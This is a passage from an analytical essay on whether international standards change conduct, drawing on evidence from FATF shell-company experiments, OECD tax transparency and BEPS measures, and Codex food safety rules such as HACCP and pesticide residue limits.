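The number was also 12 in developing countries, but it was about 10 in OECD countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. An untraceable company was therefore easiest to find in OECD countries, which had done the most to write the rule. IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* names the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Jersey among the places where firms were more likely to comply than in Britain, Australia, Canada or the United States.

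American firms ignored 78 per cent of the 2,996 emails they received, probably because many of them serve only domestic customers. Of the 660 replies, 274 offered a company without asking for identification, 324 refused, and only 62 asked for a document. The calculation above counts silence as a success because the customer does not get a company, so it makes American firms look more careful than they were when they answered.

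### Why offshore centres followed the rule more often

The most likely reason is that large countries put more pressure on offshore centres than on themselves. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the email results with a record of laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. The rich mainland economies mostly legislated first, during the 1990s. The United States, its allies and international organisations then pressed the offshore centres to catch up, and by 2010 many of those centres had stricter laws than the countries pressing them.

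Practice followed the law to some extent. Countries' legal scores in 2010 accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in how well their firms complied. The most important exception was the United States, where practice was much worse than one would expect from its laws.

FATF's own grades were a poorer guide to what firms did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which reports a related experiment, compared firms' replies with their countries' grades on three relevant Recommendations. Two of the grades predicted almost nothing, and the third explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. This was partly because the grades hardly distinguished one country from another. Nearly every country had failed, and none was fully compliant with the rule on bank customers or the matching rule for firms that set up companies. These evaluations also predate the separate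 grades for effectiveness.

The same experiment tested whether firms break the rule because they don't know it. The researchers sent 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries and varied the wording at random. Some emails made only the basic request. Others mentioned FATF's identification rule, and some of these added either that breaking it could bring legal penalties or that reputable businessmen want to do the right thing.

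The wording made little difference across the whole sample, but firms in tax havens reacted markedly to the mention of international standards. A later survey found that about 70 per cent of all firms had never heard of those standards, though awareness was higher in tax havens.

That result fits poorly with the managerial view that Chayes and Chayes proposed. Ignorance was common, as they would expect, but telling firms about the rule did little to improve compliance. The test is not conclusive, because Chayes and Chayes were writing about governments and one sentence from a stranger is much less than training. It does suggest that information works better where somebody has already given people a reason to care about the rule.

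The offshore results are the best evidence that outside pressure can change conduct as well as laws, but they have no baseline, because nobody sent such emails before the pressure began. Offshore firms may always have been more careful, since selling companies to foreigners is their main trade and only a sideline for many American law firms.

### No improvement after ten years

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021. Many countries had tightened their laws on company ownership in the meantime, especially in 2012 and 2013, when FATF was revising its standards.

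| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The share of firms that required identification fell by about 5 percentage points, but most of that drop corresponds to a rise in refusals, which also keep companies from people who might misuse them. The share offering an untraceable company rose only slightly. The researchers had to compile a new list of firms for the second round, so small changes between rounds are weak evidence of a change in practice. We can be more confident that the results show no sign of the improvement the new laws were supposed to bring.

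Britain and the European Union were the leading supporters of public registers of company owners, the main reform of the decade. The registers required people to declare that they owned a company, but not to prove it. Findley and colleagues found an entry in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The emails tested only whether firms asked for documents, so they would have missed any benefit from these registers, but an unverified register also falls short of FATF's rule.

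Walter classed money-laundering rules as hard for outsiders to check. That is only partly true of the rule on shell companies, because a few academics checked it in most of the world by email. FATF's assessors did not test firms this way. They visit countries and interview officials, which costs more and reveals less about how firms behave.

### Whether less money is laundered

Almost every country now has the basic laws. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, credits FATF's blacklisting with the near-universal adoption of its standards. Enforcement is much weaker. In 2025 FATF reported that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Some of those countries may have few such cases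 to prosecute, but the figure suggests that many of the laws Morse counted have rarely been used.

FATF's leaders have been as blunt as its critics. In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, said "there's a 100% failure rate" in the checks that banks are supposed to make. Two years later its president, Marcus Pleyer, complained that most supervisors and compliance officers make sure forms are filled in correctly but don't focus on the real risks. The email experiments support this complaint, since firms treated high-risk and low-risk customers in much the same way.

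Some critics go further and call the whole system a failure. Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter described it as a "Potemkin village", a respectable front with little behind it. Scandals at large Western banks, including the biggest in Scandinavia, lend this criticism some support, because those banks operated in founding members of FATF under some of the strictest rules anywhere.

Nobody has good figures for how much money criminals launder, however, so it is difficult to prove that laundering has not fallen. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse found that they became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing, but cautioned that these governments may also have been taking other measures against terrorism.

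FATF has responded by adding the effectiveness grades and making poor grades a possible reason to list a country. Morse reports that FATF now also wants to look at how much criminal money countries freeze and recover. These changes make it harder for countries to adopt the standards in name only, but they also make the assessors' job harder, because checking whether a law exists is much simpler than agreeing on what an effective one would achieve.

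### Who pays for the threat

Foreign banks often decide that business in a small, poor country doesn't justify the extra checks. Some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have a single regional one, which can charge more for its services. For a time, no foreign banks were willing to serve Vanuatu and Nauru. FATF is only partly responsible for this retreat, because the Basel III rules also contributed. FATF has urged banks to judge customers individually instead of cutting off whole countries, but it cannot make them do so.

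Complying is expensive too. Al Jarani argues that developing countries cannot spare the resources to implement the standards but cannot risk being blacklisted. A government in this position may reasonably pass the laws and leave them mostly unenforced, because its few investigators have more urgent crimes to deal with. Walter's argument about compliance costs applies here even if the government is acting in good faith.

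Grey-listing has fallen heavily on Africa. After FATF added Kenya and Namibia in early 2024, 12 of the 21 countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, which argues for concentrating on countries that matter more to the financial system. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that FATF has never listed several of the world's leading suppliers of financial secrecy, including Singapore and Luxembourg.

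The threat of listing is therefore strongest against countries that depend on foreign banks and have little influence within FATF. This helps explain why the Cayman Islands complied while Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada went on selling companies to customers who showed no identification. Even if FATF listed the United States, few international banks could realistically stop dealing in dollars.

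## Tax standards: whether firmer and more precise guidance is followed more

FATF backs all its Recommendations with the same threat, so we can't use its record to judge whether governments follow firm, precise rules more than loose ones. Tax standards allow a closer comparison, because the same governments received both kinds in the same year. In 2015 the OECD and the G20 published 15 "actions" to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to countries that hardly tax them. Some are minimum standards, and the rest are suggestions of varying strength.

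### Three strengths of guidance in one package

None of the BEPS actions is legally binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Erosion and Profit Shifting (BEPS)* (2021). Heitmüller (2024) explains in *Combatting tax avoidance, the OECD way?* that a country that joins the Inclusive Framework accepts reviews of four minimum standards but should face no consequences for ignoring the rest.

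| Rule | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patent tax breaks (Action 5) | Minimum standard | A company earns 100 from a patent but did only 40% of the research in the country, so only 40 gets the low rate |
| Treaty abuse (Action 6) | Minimum standard | A company routes a dividend of 100 through a third country to pay 5 in tax instead of 30, and the tax authority can insist on the 30 |
| Country-by-country reports (Action 13) | Minimum standard | A group must report that it books 40% of its profit in a country with 1% of its staff |
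| Disputes (Action 14) | Minimum standard | Two countries each tax the same profit of 100 at 25%, and the company can ask them to settle which of them gets the 25 |
| Interest limits (Action 4) | Common approach | A subsidiary earns 100 before interest and pays 60 in interest to a sister company, but can deduct only 30 |
| Foreign-company rules (Action 3) | Recommendation | A subsidiary in a country without income tax receives 100 in interest, and the parent's country taxes it at 25% |

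The interest limit is only a common approach, but it sets an exact formula. A company can deduct interest up to a fixed share of its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Foreign-company rules are much looser. Each country decides what counts as controlling a foreign company, and whether to tax all of that company's income or only passive income such as interest and royalties.

### How many countries took up each rule

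The OECD's *BEPS Actions* gives the number of jurisdictions with each kind of rule in 2026, when the Inclusive Framework had 146 members.

| Rule | Strength | 2019 | 2026 | Share of 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory country-by-country reports | Minimum standard | (no figure) | 120 | 82% |
| Interest limits of any kind | Common approach | 67 | 89 | 61% |
| Foreign-company rules | Recommendation | 49 | 57 | 39% |

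(The OECD's summary for 2025 sets 106 interest limits against the 67 of 2019. That exaggerates the growth, because some countries have more than one such rule. The 106 rules belonged to 87 jurisdictions.)

The ranking is what we would expect if governments follow firmer guidance more, but it depends on counting interest limits of a kind the 2015 report didn't recommend. The report recommended a limit based on earnings. Only 45 jurisdictions reported one, so on that count the common approach on interest has fewer followers than the recommendation on foreign-company rules, which 57 have. The ranking also counts "thin capitalisation" rules, found in 44 jurisdictions, which limit a company's debt in relation to its equity. Under a ratio of 3 to 1, a subsidiary with equity of 100 can deduct the interest on 300 of debt, however little it earns.

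Both counts also include up to 27 EU members that a 2016 directive requires to have an earnings-based interest limit and foreign-company rules. Without them, about 30 jurisdictions have foreign-company rules and fewer than 20 have the recommended interest limit. Heitmüller describes the EU as a "hardening agent" that turns OECD work into common obligations for its members. The OECD text therefore still matters in Europe, but whether a measure was labeled a common approach or a recommendation makes no difference there, because the directive made both equally binding.

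Some of these countries also had little to change. The recommended interest limit was modelled on rules in Germany and other European countries, and the United States had introduced foreign-company rules in 1962.

The Inclusive Framework also grew, from 139 members in August 2021 to 146 in January 2026. New members that already had such rules could account for much of the increase of 8 in members with foreign-company rules, but not for the increase of 22 in members with interest limits.

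Countries also differ in how much they need each rule. A foreign-company rule mainly protects countries where multinationals have their headquarters, and 36 of the 57 jurisdictions with such a rule are high-income. An interest limit is useful to any country that hosts a subsidiary. Even if the OECD had swapped the two labels, interest limits would probably still be more common than foreign-company rules.

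A more general problem is that the negotiators chose the labels. The Congressional Research Service explains that the proposals outside the four minimum standards remained less specific because countries had not agreed on them. Governments that agree on a rule are more likely both to give it a strong label and to adopt it, so comparing labels cannot separate the label's effect from that of prior agreement. Downs and colleagues described the same selection problem for treaties.

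### What the reviews changed

The patent standard is better evidence, because it required some countries to give up tax breaks they already had. Before the project, a company could often move a patent to a country with a low rate on patent income without doing any research there. Under the minimum standard, the tax break must be proportional to the research the company did in that country.

The OECD's database for 2026 covers 65 of these tax regimes in 50 jurisdictions. Reviewers found 46 of them not harmful, including 26 that governments had amended to meet the standard. Governments had closed another 11 to new companies. That makes

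26 + 11 = 37 of 65,

or 57 per cent, that changed in the direction the standard required. A count of countries with foreign-company rules can't provide this kind of evidence, because it mixes old rules with new ones.

The change has limits. Companies already in a regime when it closed could often keep the benefit until the end of 2026. A country can also comply while charging no tax on patent income, as long as the research took place there, and 18 jurisdictions have zero-rate regimes. Six regimes were still awaiting amendment or abolition in January 2026, the same number as a year earlier, and five of them offered a full exemption.

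It is also hard to separate the effect of the reviews from that of outside pressure. The EU blacklists non-cooperative tax jurisdictions outside its borders, and failing to implement the minimum standards can put a country on the list. Heitmüller cites research suggesting that this threat led some countries to commit to the standards, but considers it unclear whether it also makes them implement the standards effectively. Since minimum standards come with a commitment, a review and the possibility of blacklisting, their success can't be credited to any one of these.

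The reporting standard has had a smaller visible effect on companies. *Multinational Firms in Tax Havens* finds that multinationals owned more than 50,000 legal entities in tax havens at the peak in 2015. European groups modestly reduced their number of haven entities after they had to file country-by-country reports, but the total was still substantial in 2021. The effect may be smaller because the standard requires countries to collect and send the reports, but no minimum standard requires the receiving country to use them in an audit.

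Heitmüller concludes more broadly from this that nothing in the package requires a country to defend itself against tax avoidance. The dispute standard even protects companies from tax authorities. The United States could adopt all four standards with limited changes, partly because it had no patent regime to reform. A country can therefore comply well with the minimum standards and still have a great deal of tax avoidance.

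### Exchange on request and the charge of mock compliance

Governments trying to catch people who hide money abroad used a loose standard first and a more exacting one later, which allows a comparison over time. Under the older standard, a tax authority could ask a foreign counterpart about a taxpayer's bank account. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) explain in *Hidden Treasures* that the authority had to name a specific taxpayer and show that the information was "foreseeably relevant" to its tax laws, so it couldn't ask for a list of all its residents with accounts in Switzerland. It also needed a treaty with each tax haven, which could take years to negotiate.

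In 2000 the OECD tried to pressure tax havens by blacklisting 35 jurisdictions. Meinzer (2012), in *The Creeping Futility of the Global Forum's Peer Reviews*, a briefing for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, recounts that the havens and their political allies effectively blocked the project behind the list. The OECD then invited six havens, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, to help write the standard for exchanging information. In April 2009 the OECD and the G20 set a threshold of 12 treaties for havens to join a white list. Those that fell short went on a black or grey list.

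Twelve treaties is a precise target, and anyone can check whether a country has met it. But it counts signatures, and a haven could sign a treaty knowing that few foreign authorities would ever have enough evidence to make a request. The target was precise about the number of treaties rather than their effect, a problem similar to Thailand's when it applied an exact capital ratio to generously valued loans.

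Peer reviews of how countries carried out the standard began in 2010. Meinzer argued that they tested the wrong thing, because a country could pass without recording who ultimately owned its companies. The Global Forum also published no comprehensive statistics on the information countries exchanged, so nobody could tell whether the exercise was more than "window-dressing". The political economist Richard Woodward described the OECD's whole transparency regime as "mock compliance". Meinzer conceded that some countries had changed their laws and that investigators could more easily get evidence in cases they already knew about.

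The Global Forum has since addressed some of these complaints. The second round of reviews, which began in 2016, covers the ultimate owners of companies and bank accounts and, according to the OECD, assesses a country's laws and its practice separately. Developing countries sent 4,659 requests for tax information in 2024, 43 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). The charge of mock compliance is therefore less convincing now than it was in 2012, though a tax authority still needs a suspect before it can make a request.

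### A standard that needs no suspicion

Automatic exchange removes that requirement. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in July 2014, a bank must identify accounts held by residents of other participating countries. It reports their balances and income to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the owners' home countries every September. If a shell company holds the account, the bank must find the person behind it. The home country's tax authority can then compare the bank's figures with the owner's tax return.

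The idea spread from the United States, whose 2010 Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) forced foreign banks to report accounts belonging to Americans. Other governments then wanted the same information about their own residents. This is the pattern Simmons described, in which a country with a dominant market writes a rule and others respond. But the United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It receives data under its own law and does not give equivalent information in return.

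By 2026, 129 jurisdictions had committed to automatic exchange, 54 of them developing countries, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. This is some evidence against Drezner's theory, since the standard spread widely without the participation of the United States, one of his two great powers. The evidence would be stronger if the United States had opposed the standard rather than provided the model for it.

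### What happened to deposits in tax havens

Nobody can observe hidden wealth directly, so economists look at how much money residents of one country hold in the banks of another. The Bank for International Settlements collects these figures every quarter. If people use havens to evade tax and come to believe that their tax authority will find out, deposits in those havens should fall.

Treaties that provide for information exchange may also attract honest deposits by giving investors more legal certainty. To allow for this, Beer and colleagues compared the change in deposits in havens with the change in ordinary countries that made similar agreements.

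Menkhoff and Miethe (2017), in *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?*, followed 1,397 pairs of countries from 2003 to 2017. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, studied the standard's first three years. Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Information*, combined the same kind of data with records of individual bank transfers.

| Study | Exchange on request | Automatic exchange |
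|---|---|---|
| Menkhoff and Miethe | Deposits in havens fall 27.5%, but the effect fades | A similar initial fall |
| Beer and colleagues | A fall of about 10%, which could be chance | A fall of 25% |
| Casi and colleagues | (not estimated) | A fall of 11.5% |
| Alstadsæter and colleagues | (not estimated) | A fall of 26% |

The estimates for automatic exchange differ less than they appear. An earlier version of the study by Casi and colleagues found an overall fall of 11.9 per cent, but a fall of 27.9 per cent when it excluded havens inside the EU, where banks had been sharing some information since 2005. Beer and colleagues' estimate is also fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of 13 to 37 per cent.

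The more serious disagreement is about whether the effect lasts. Menkhoff and Miethe found that on-request treaties also worked at first, but that the effect wore off and treaties signed after 2010 had no effect. They suspect that evaders adapt to each new measure and will adapt to automatic exchange too. They could not test this because their data end in 2017, the year countries first exchanged information under the standard. Beer and colleagues had only two more quarters of data. These studies are good evidence that account holders reacted to the new standard, but much weaker evidence that they stopped evading tax.

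Some of them may have moved their money to the United States. Casi and colleagues estimate that deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion in the short term, while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. These are separate estimates, and nobody traced the money from havens to the United States. The American increase is larger than the fall in havens, so at least some of it came from elsewhere. Still, Beer and colleagues found that deposits from offshore centres into the United States rose after the country made agreements with other governments to carry out FATCA. The agreements removed the threat of a withholding tax, and the United States offered little information in exchange.

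Account holders can also avoid the standard in other ways. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research on people who bought foreign citizenship or put their money into property, which the standard does not cover. Casi, Mardan and Muddasani (2022), in *So close and yet so far*, studied an EU law that requires disclosure of aggressive tax arrangements. Foreign deposits fell in EU countries that enforced the law strongly, but some of the money seems to have moved to countries that required less of advisers. This is a general weakness of exact rules, because evaders can use a precise list of what banks must report to work out what banks need not report.

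### The same text with strong and weak enforcement

The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) judges that 97 per cent of 118 jurisdictions have the laws for automatic exchange fully or substantially in place. Peer review probably helped, since governments had dealt with 735 of the reviewers' 966 recommendations for changes to the laws.

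Practice was worse. Reviewers examined practice in 108 jurisdictions, mostly in 2022, and found 63 per cent on track, 18 per cent partially compliant and 19 per cent non-compliant. The Bahamas, Belize and Kuwait all had complete laws but failing grades for practice. The usual problem was that governments passed on their banks' reports without properly checking that they were accurate and complete.

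Alstadsæter and colleagues tested whether this matters to account holders, using data on bank transfers into Norway from 41 havens. Before the standard, someone who wanted to hide money might have a Panamanian shell company hold a Swiss account. The researchers compared transfers from such accounts, which automatic exchange exposes, with transfers from accounts whose owner lived in the same haven as the bank, which it should hardly affect. Transfers from the exposed accounts rose by as much as 73 per cent where the haven enforced the standard strictly, but did not change where enforcement was weak. The rise was presumably due to some owners bringing their money home.

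This is some of the best evidence on nominal adoption in any field, because the havens had adopted the same text and the money was going to the same country. It agrees with Christensen and colleagues' findings on accounting standards. The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that havens choose how strictly to enforce, and richer ones can afford to do more. The results held when they excluded countries with high GDP. Their measure of enforcement drew on international monitoring of each country, which suggests that monitoring can detect real differences in practice, although FATF's older grades mostly failed to do so.

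The receiving country also has to use the data. Deposits in havens fell almost twice as much among residents of countries with highly digitised tax administrations as among residents of countries with less digitised ones. In *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026) studied South Africa, where the tax authority had the data but used little of it. They matched reports on more than a million foreign accounts belonging to South Africans with the owners' tax returns.

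South Africans had been declaring about $200 million a year in foreign financial income. That doubled to about $400 million around 2016 and 2017, when automatic exchange began, and stayed there. But foreign banks were reporting about $800 million, so half of the income was still missing from tax returns. Taxpayers who failed to declare foreign income were only about 1 percentage point more likely to have an audit correct their return than similar taxpayers who declared it, on top of a normal rate of about 10 per cent. The added risk was much higher for people with large foreign incomes, who accounted for most of the improvement.

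The South African result partly supports both the pressure and the learning explanations. The standard roughly doubled declared income even though the tax authority did not check most of the data, so an exact rule can change conduct before an agency is fully competent. The half still undeclared is an enforcement problem that more training and better computers might reduce. African tax administrations report similar trouble acting on the information, according to the African Tax Administration Forum's *Bridging the Gap Between Tax Transparency and Revenue Outcomes*.

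The studies suggest that more precise guidance is generally followed more. Automatic exchange works better than exchange on request mainly because it leaves officials less to decide. Banks do not have to judge what is "foreseeably relevant", and havens cannot withhold information just because nobody has requested it. Precision had much less effect where it applied only to signatures, as with the 12 treaties, or where nobody checked what the banks reported.

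### A minimum tax that others can collect

The OECD designed its latest large tax project, the global minimum tax, to make refusal unprofitable for countries. Under it, a large multinational should pay at least 15 per cent on its profits in each country where it operates. If a subsidiary earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, the parent company's country can collect the other 10. If that country declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it instead. The low-tax country can't protect the company from the tax by staying out, so it may as well collect the 10 itself.

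The minimum tax goes well beyond the older foreign-company rules, which governments often designed to protect only their own revenue. Heitmüller mentions a South African tax committee that did not want the country to become a "world tax police". The minimum tax gives the parent company's country a reason to take on that role, because that country keeps the money it collects.

By August 2021, 133 countries had endorsed the plan. It is a "common approach", which means that no country has to adopt the tax, but any that does must follow the agreed design. The EU then made the tax binding on its members, most of which have applied it since 2024. As with interest limits, European law influenced adoption more than the plan's formal status did. Countries could also collect tax that another country had left uncollected, which gave them a further reason to adopt it.

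The United States has not adopted the tax. In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that a country could otherwise charge on profits they earn outside it. It did so on the ground that the United States has its own minimum taxes. A country can still charge a minimum tax on the profits that American companies earn within its borders. A small haven that refuses the tax loses revenue to its neighbours, but the United States was able to negotiate an exemption.

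## Food safety standards: whether general principles spread further than exact limits

In tax, governments generally followed the more precise standards more closely. Food safety seems to show the opposite. The Codex Alimentarius Commission has written a general method for keeping food safe, which many countries have put into law. It has also set thousands of exact limits on chemicals in food, but several of the largest markets mostly use different limits. The same members adopt both kinds of text. FAO, the UN's food agency, lists them as 188 countries and the European Union.

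### One oven and seven principles

The general method is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP. It reduces a firm's reliance on testing finished food, which misses rare contamination. If one pack in a thousand contains Salmonella, a factory that tests 60 packs will usually find nothing, because the chance that all 60 are clean is

0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94.

Under HACCP, the factory instead controls the steps at which its food could become unsafe. The seven principles appear in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022). A factory that cooks chicken pieces might apply them like this:

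1. Analyse the hazards. Raw chicken can carry Salmonella, and cooking kills it.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. The oven is one, because no later step would kill the bacteria.
3. Set a critical limit, which separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. The factory chooses two minutes at 70°C in the centre of the thickest piece.
4. Monitor the step. A worker puts a thermometer into a piece from every batch.
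5. Decide in advance what to do when something goes wrong. A batch that reaches only 66°C goes back into the oven or into the bin.
6. Validate the plan and verify that it works. The factory gets evidence that its limit kills enough bacteria, and later checks its thermometers and tests some of the cooked chicken.
7. Keep records of all this.

The factory, not Codex, chose 70°C. Britain's Food Standards Agency treats ten minutes at 65°C, two minutes at 70°C and thirty seconds at 75°C as equally safe, so requiring a single temperature internationally would rule out some safe ways of cooking chicken. It would also be no use to a firm that sells oysters. Codex lets national authorities choose whether to apply its principles through legislation, regulation or guidance, and it qualifies much of its advice with "where necessary" or "where appropriate".

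HACCP gives governments general principles, under which each factory sets its own exact limits. An inspector can easily see that a batch reached only 66°C when the factory's minimum was 70°C, but cannot say whether a country has "controlled its hazards".

Codex has sometimes chosen general principles over exact limits. In 1996 its hygiene committee considered a proposal to add bacterial limits to the international butter standard. According to its report, the committee declined because it judged that the limits would protect consumers no better than the general principles and a HACCP plan would (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1996).

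### How much of HACCP's spread was due to Codex

The American food company Pillsbury developed HACCP in the 1960s, with NASA and the US Army, to make safe food for astronauts. A US advisory committee later specified the seven principles, and both that committee and Codex further defined the method, as Food Safety Magazine recounts. Codex adopted HACCP guidelines in 1993. Its hygiene committee decided to improve them and put the United States in charge of the working group, according to a Codex Alimentarius Commission report.

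Legal requirements appeared at about the same time. A 1993 European directive required food businesses to identify and control the steps critical to safety. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a HACCP rule for seafood in December 1995, and the Department of Agriculture issued one for meat and poultry in July 1996. Since 2006, an EU regulation has required nearly all food businesses except farms and other primary producers to have procedures based on HACCP.

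Codex probably had little to do with the American rules. Its text largely described what American experts already recommended, and the meat rule followed a 1993 E. coli outbreak, caused by undercooked hamburgers, that killed four children. Codex's influence is easier to see in Europe. The 1993 directive contained only some of the seven principles and did not require firms to keep records, while the later regulation included all seven and referred to Codex. European governments might well have tightened the law anyway after the food scares of the 1990s, but Codex seems to have shaped what they wrote.

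The evidence of influence is clearer in India. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) said the 2020 revision of the Codex text had "prompted the need" to revise India's national HACCP standard. The bureau rephrased the principles and expanded the advice for small firms to match the Codex text. It is hard to think of another reason for India to make those changes at that time, though the revised standard isn't evidence that Indian dairies changed their practices.

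*Standardising through concepts* (Demortain, 2007) attributes the spread of HACCP to scientific experts, who turned existing practices into a concept that regulators could transfer from one country to another. This resembles Slaughter's account of officials who learn through networks. The experts may have made HACCP easy to copy, but exporters also needed it to sell in large markets. The American seafood rule, for example, covers foreign processors that sell to the United States, so a Thai shrimp exporter needed a HACCP plan regardless of the Thai government's view of Codex.

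Many countries now have HACCP in their national legislation, according to FoodNavigator-LATAM's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025). Adopting HACCP is an easier test to meet than matching an exact limit, because two countries can both count as having adopted it while requiring very different things of a sandwich shop. A country counts as following an exact Codex limit only if it sets the same number.

### What a residue limit means

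A maximum residue limit is the highest concentration of a pesticide or veterinary drug that the law allows in a food, usually in milligrams per kilogram. The Codex Alimentarius Commission had adopted 6,453 of these limits for pesticides by the end of 2024, according to its *Pesticide Residues in Foods and Feeds Database*.

A pesticide limit is based on how much residue remains when farmers use the pesticide as the label directs. Scientists then check that people who eat the food will not take in too much. The limit therefore does not mark the point at which food becomes dangerous. Two countries can both do this work carefully and still arrive at different limits for the same pesticide. If one has more insects and its farmers need to spray more often, its limit may have to be higher, and both limits may be safe.

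FAO's *Understanding international harmonization of pesticide maximum residue limits with Codex standards* (2020) compared 82 Codex limits for rice with the limits in 19 economies that produce or trade a lot of rice. Where a country had no limit of its own, the study used the country's fallback rule, which could be the Codex limit, a very low default limit, or a ban on any residue. The table gives results for eight of the 19 economies.

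| | Same as Codex | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| Brazil | 55 | 16 | 11 |
| China | 36 | 38 | 8 |
| Japan | 17 | 60 | 5 |
| European Union | 14 | 64 | 4 |
| United States | 12 | 54 | 16 |
| Philippines | 6 | 71 | 5 |

Most of the countries that follow Codex closely are developing countries, though the Philippines shows that this is not a firm rule. Bangladesh's rice limits match Codex exactly because it sets none of its own and uses the Codex ones. For a government with few toxicologists, this takes much less work than assessing each pesticide itself.

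The European figures partly reflect how countries classify rice. Codex has separate limits for rice with its husk on, husked rice and polished rice, while the EU sets limits almost only for husked rice. As a result, 63 of the 82 Codex limits have no EU counterpart, and the EU applies its default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram in those cases. Even where the EU did have a limit for the same pesticide and the same kind of rice, only 5 of 19 limits were identical to the Codex limit.

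### Measuring the distance from Codex

A count like this treats a limit slightly below the Codex one the same as a limit a hundred times lower. Li and Beghin (2014), in *Protectionism indices for non-tariff measures*, measured the size of the difference. For each combination of chemical and food, their score is

exp[(Codex limit − national limit) ÷ Codex limit].

If Codex and the country both allow 1 milligram per kilogram, the score is e⁰ = 1. A national limit of 0.5 scores e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65, and one of 0.01 scores e⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 2.69. A looser limit of 2 scores e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. A country's index is an average of its scores. The index uses an exponential so that the score rises faster as a limit gets stricter, because the last reductions are usually the hardest for farmers to meet.

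Beghin's *The Protectionism of Food Safety Standards in International Agricultural Trade*, which uses 2012 data on 77 countries, reports that 29 fully complied with Codex, 18 used EU limits, and 22 set at least some of their own. Mexico had adopted the American limits. Australia, Japan and Taiwan were the strictest, largely because of their default rules for cases where they had no specific limit. Japan's specific limits were slightly looser than Codex on average, and only its defaults made it one of the strictest countries.

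Much of the gap between national limits and Codex may therefore exist because nobody has got round to setting a limit. An exporter can apply for one, but FAO found that this can take from a few months to six years, and exporters in poor countries may lack the money or data to apply. Codex has a backlog too, because requests to its scientific advisers far exceed what they can handle.

Li and Beghin's index of protectionism measures only strictness, so a government would get the same score whether it set a strict limit to protect its farmers from imports or because its voters worry about pesticides. Beghin accepts that departing from Codex does not by itself show a protectionist motive.

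Some departures from Codex limits are official policy. According to HSE's *Codex MRLs*, Great Britain's regulator adopts a new Codex limit only if it is higher than the existing British limit and the regulator finds no risk to British consumers. This procedure can therefore only loosen British limits.

### A voluntary standard with legal consequences

Since 1995, Codex standards have had a legal status that few other voluntary texts have. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), a food safety rule is presumed legal if it conforms to Codex. A country can set a stricter rule, but the rule must have a scientific justification, treat similar products from all countries alike, and restrict trade no more than necessary. If the country loses a dispute over the rule and keeps the rule anyway, the country that complained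 can retaliate with tariffs.

The agreement works mainly against rules that are too strict, because those keep imports out. A country with very loose limits doesn't block other countries' exports, so no foreign government has a reason to sue it. Beghin found limits much looser than the Codex ones in South Africa, Sri Lanka and Albania, and worried that they might not protect consumers there.

The best-known test of the SPS Agreement was a dispute over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the EU had banned. Adopting Codex limits for these hormones would have implied that small residues were safe, and in 1991 Codex members voted against it. They voted again in July 1995, six months after the agreement took effect, and adopted the limits by 33 to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO ruled that the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment.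 The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, a small amount for a market of the EU's size.

The rice limits suggest that the agreement has had a modest effect more generally. In FAO's comparison of national limits from 2019, almost 25 years after the agreement took effect, the largest markets still matched few of the Codex limits. The countries that matched the most had another good reason to do so, since using Codex limits saved them the cost of their own assessments, and it is hard to say how many of them would have used those limits without the WTO.

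### A limit that passed by two votes

In July 2012 Codex members adopted limits on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. The limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. The vote was 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

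An independent scientific committee had advised that these ractopamine residues would not harm people. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted the limits because their farmers used the drug and a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge countries that banned it, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains. The EU and China banned their own farmers from using the drug, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012).

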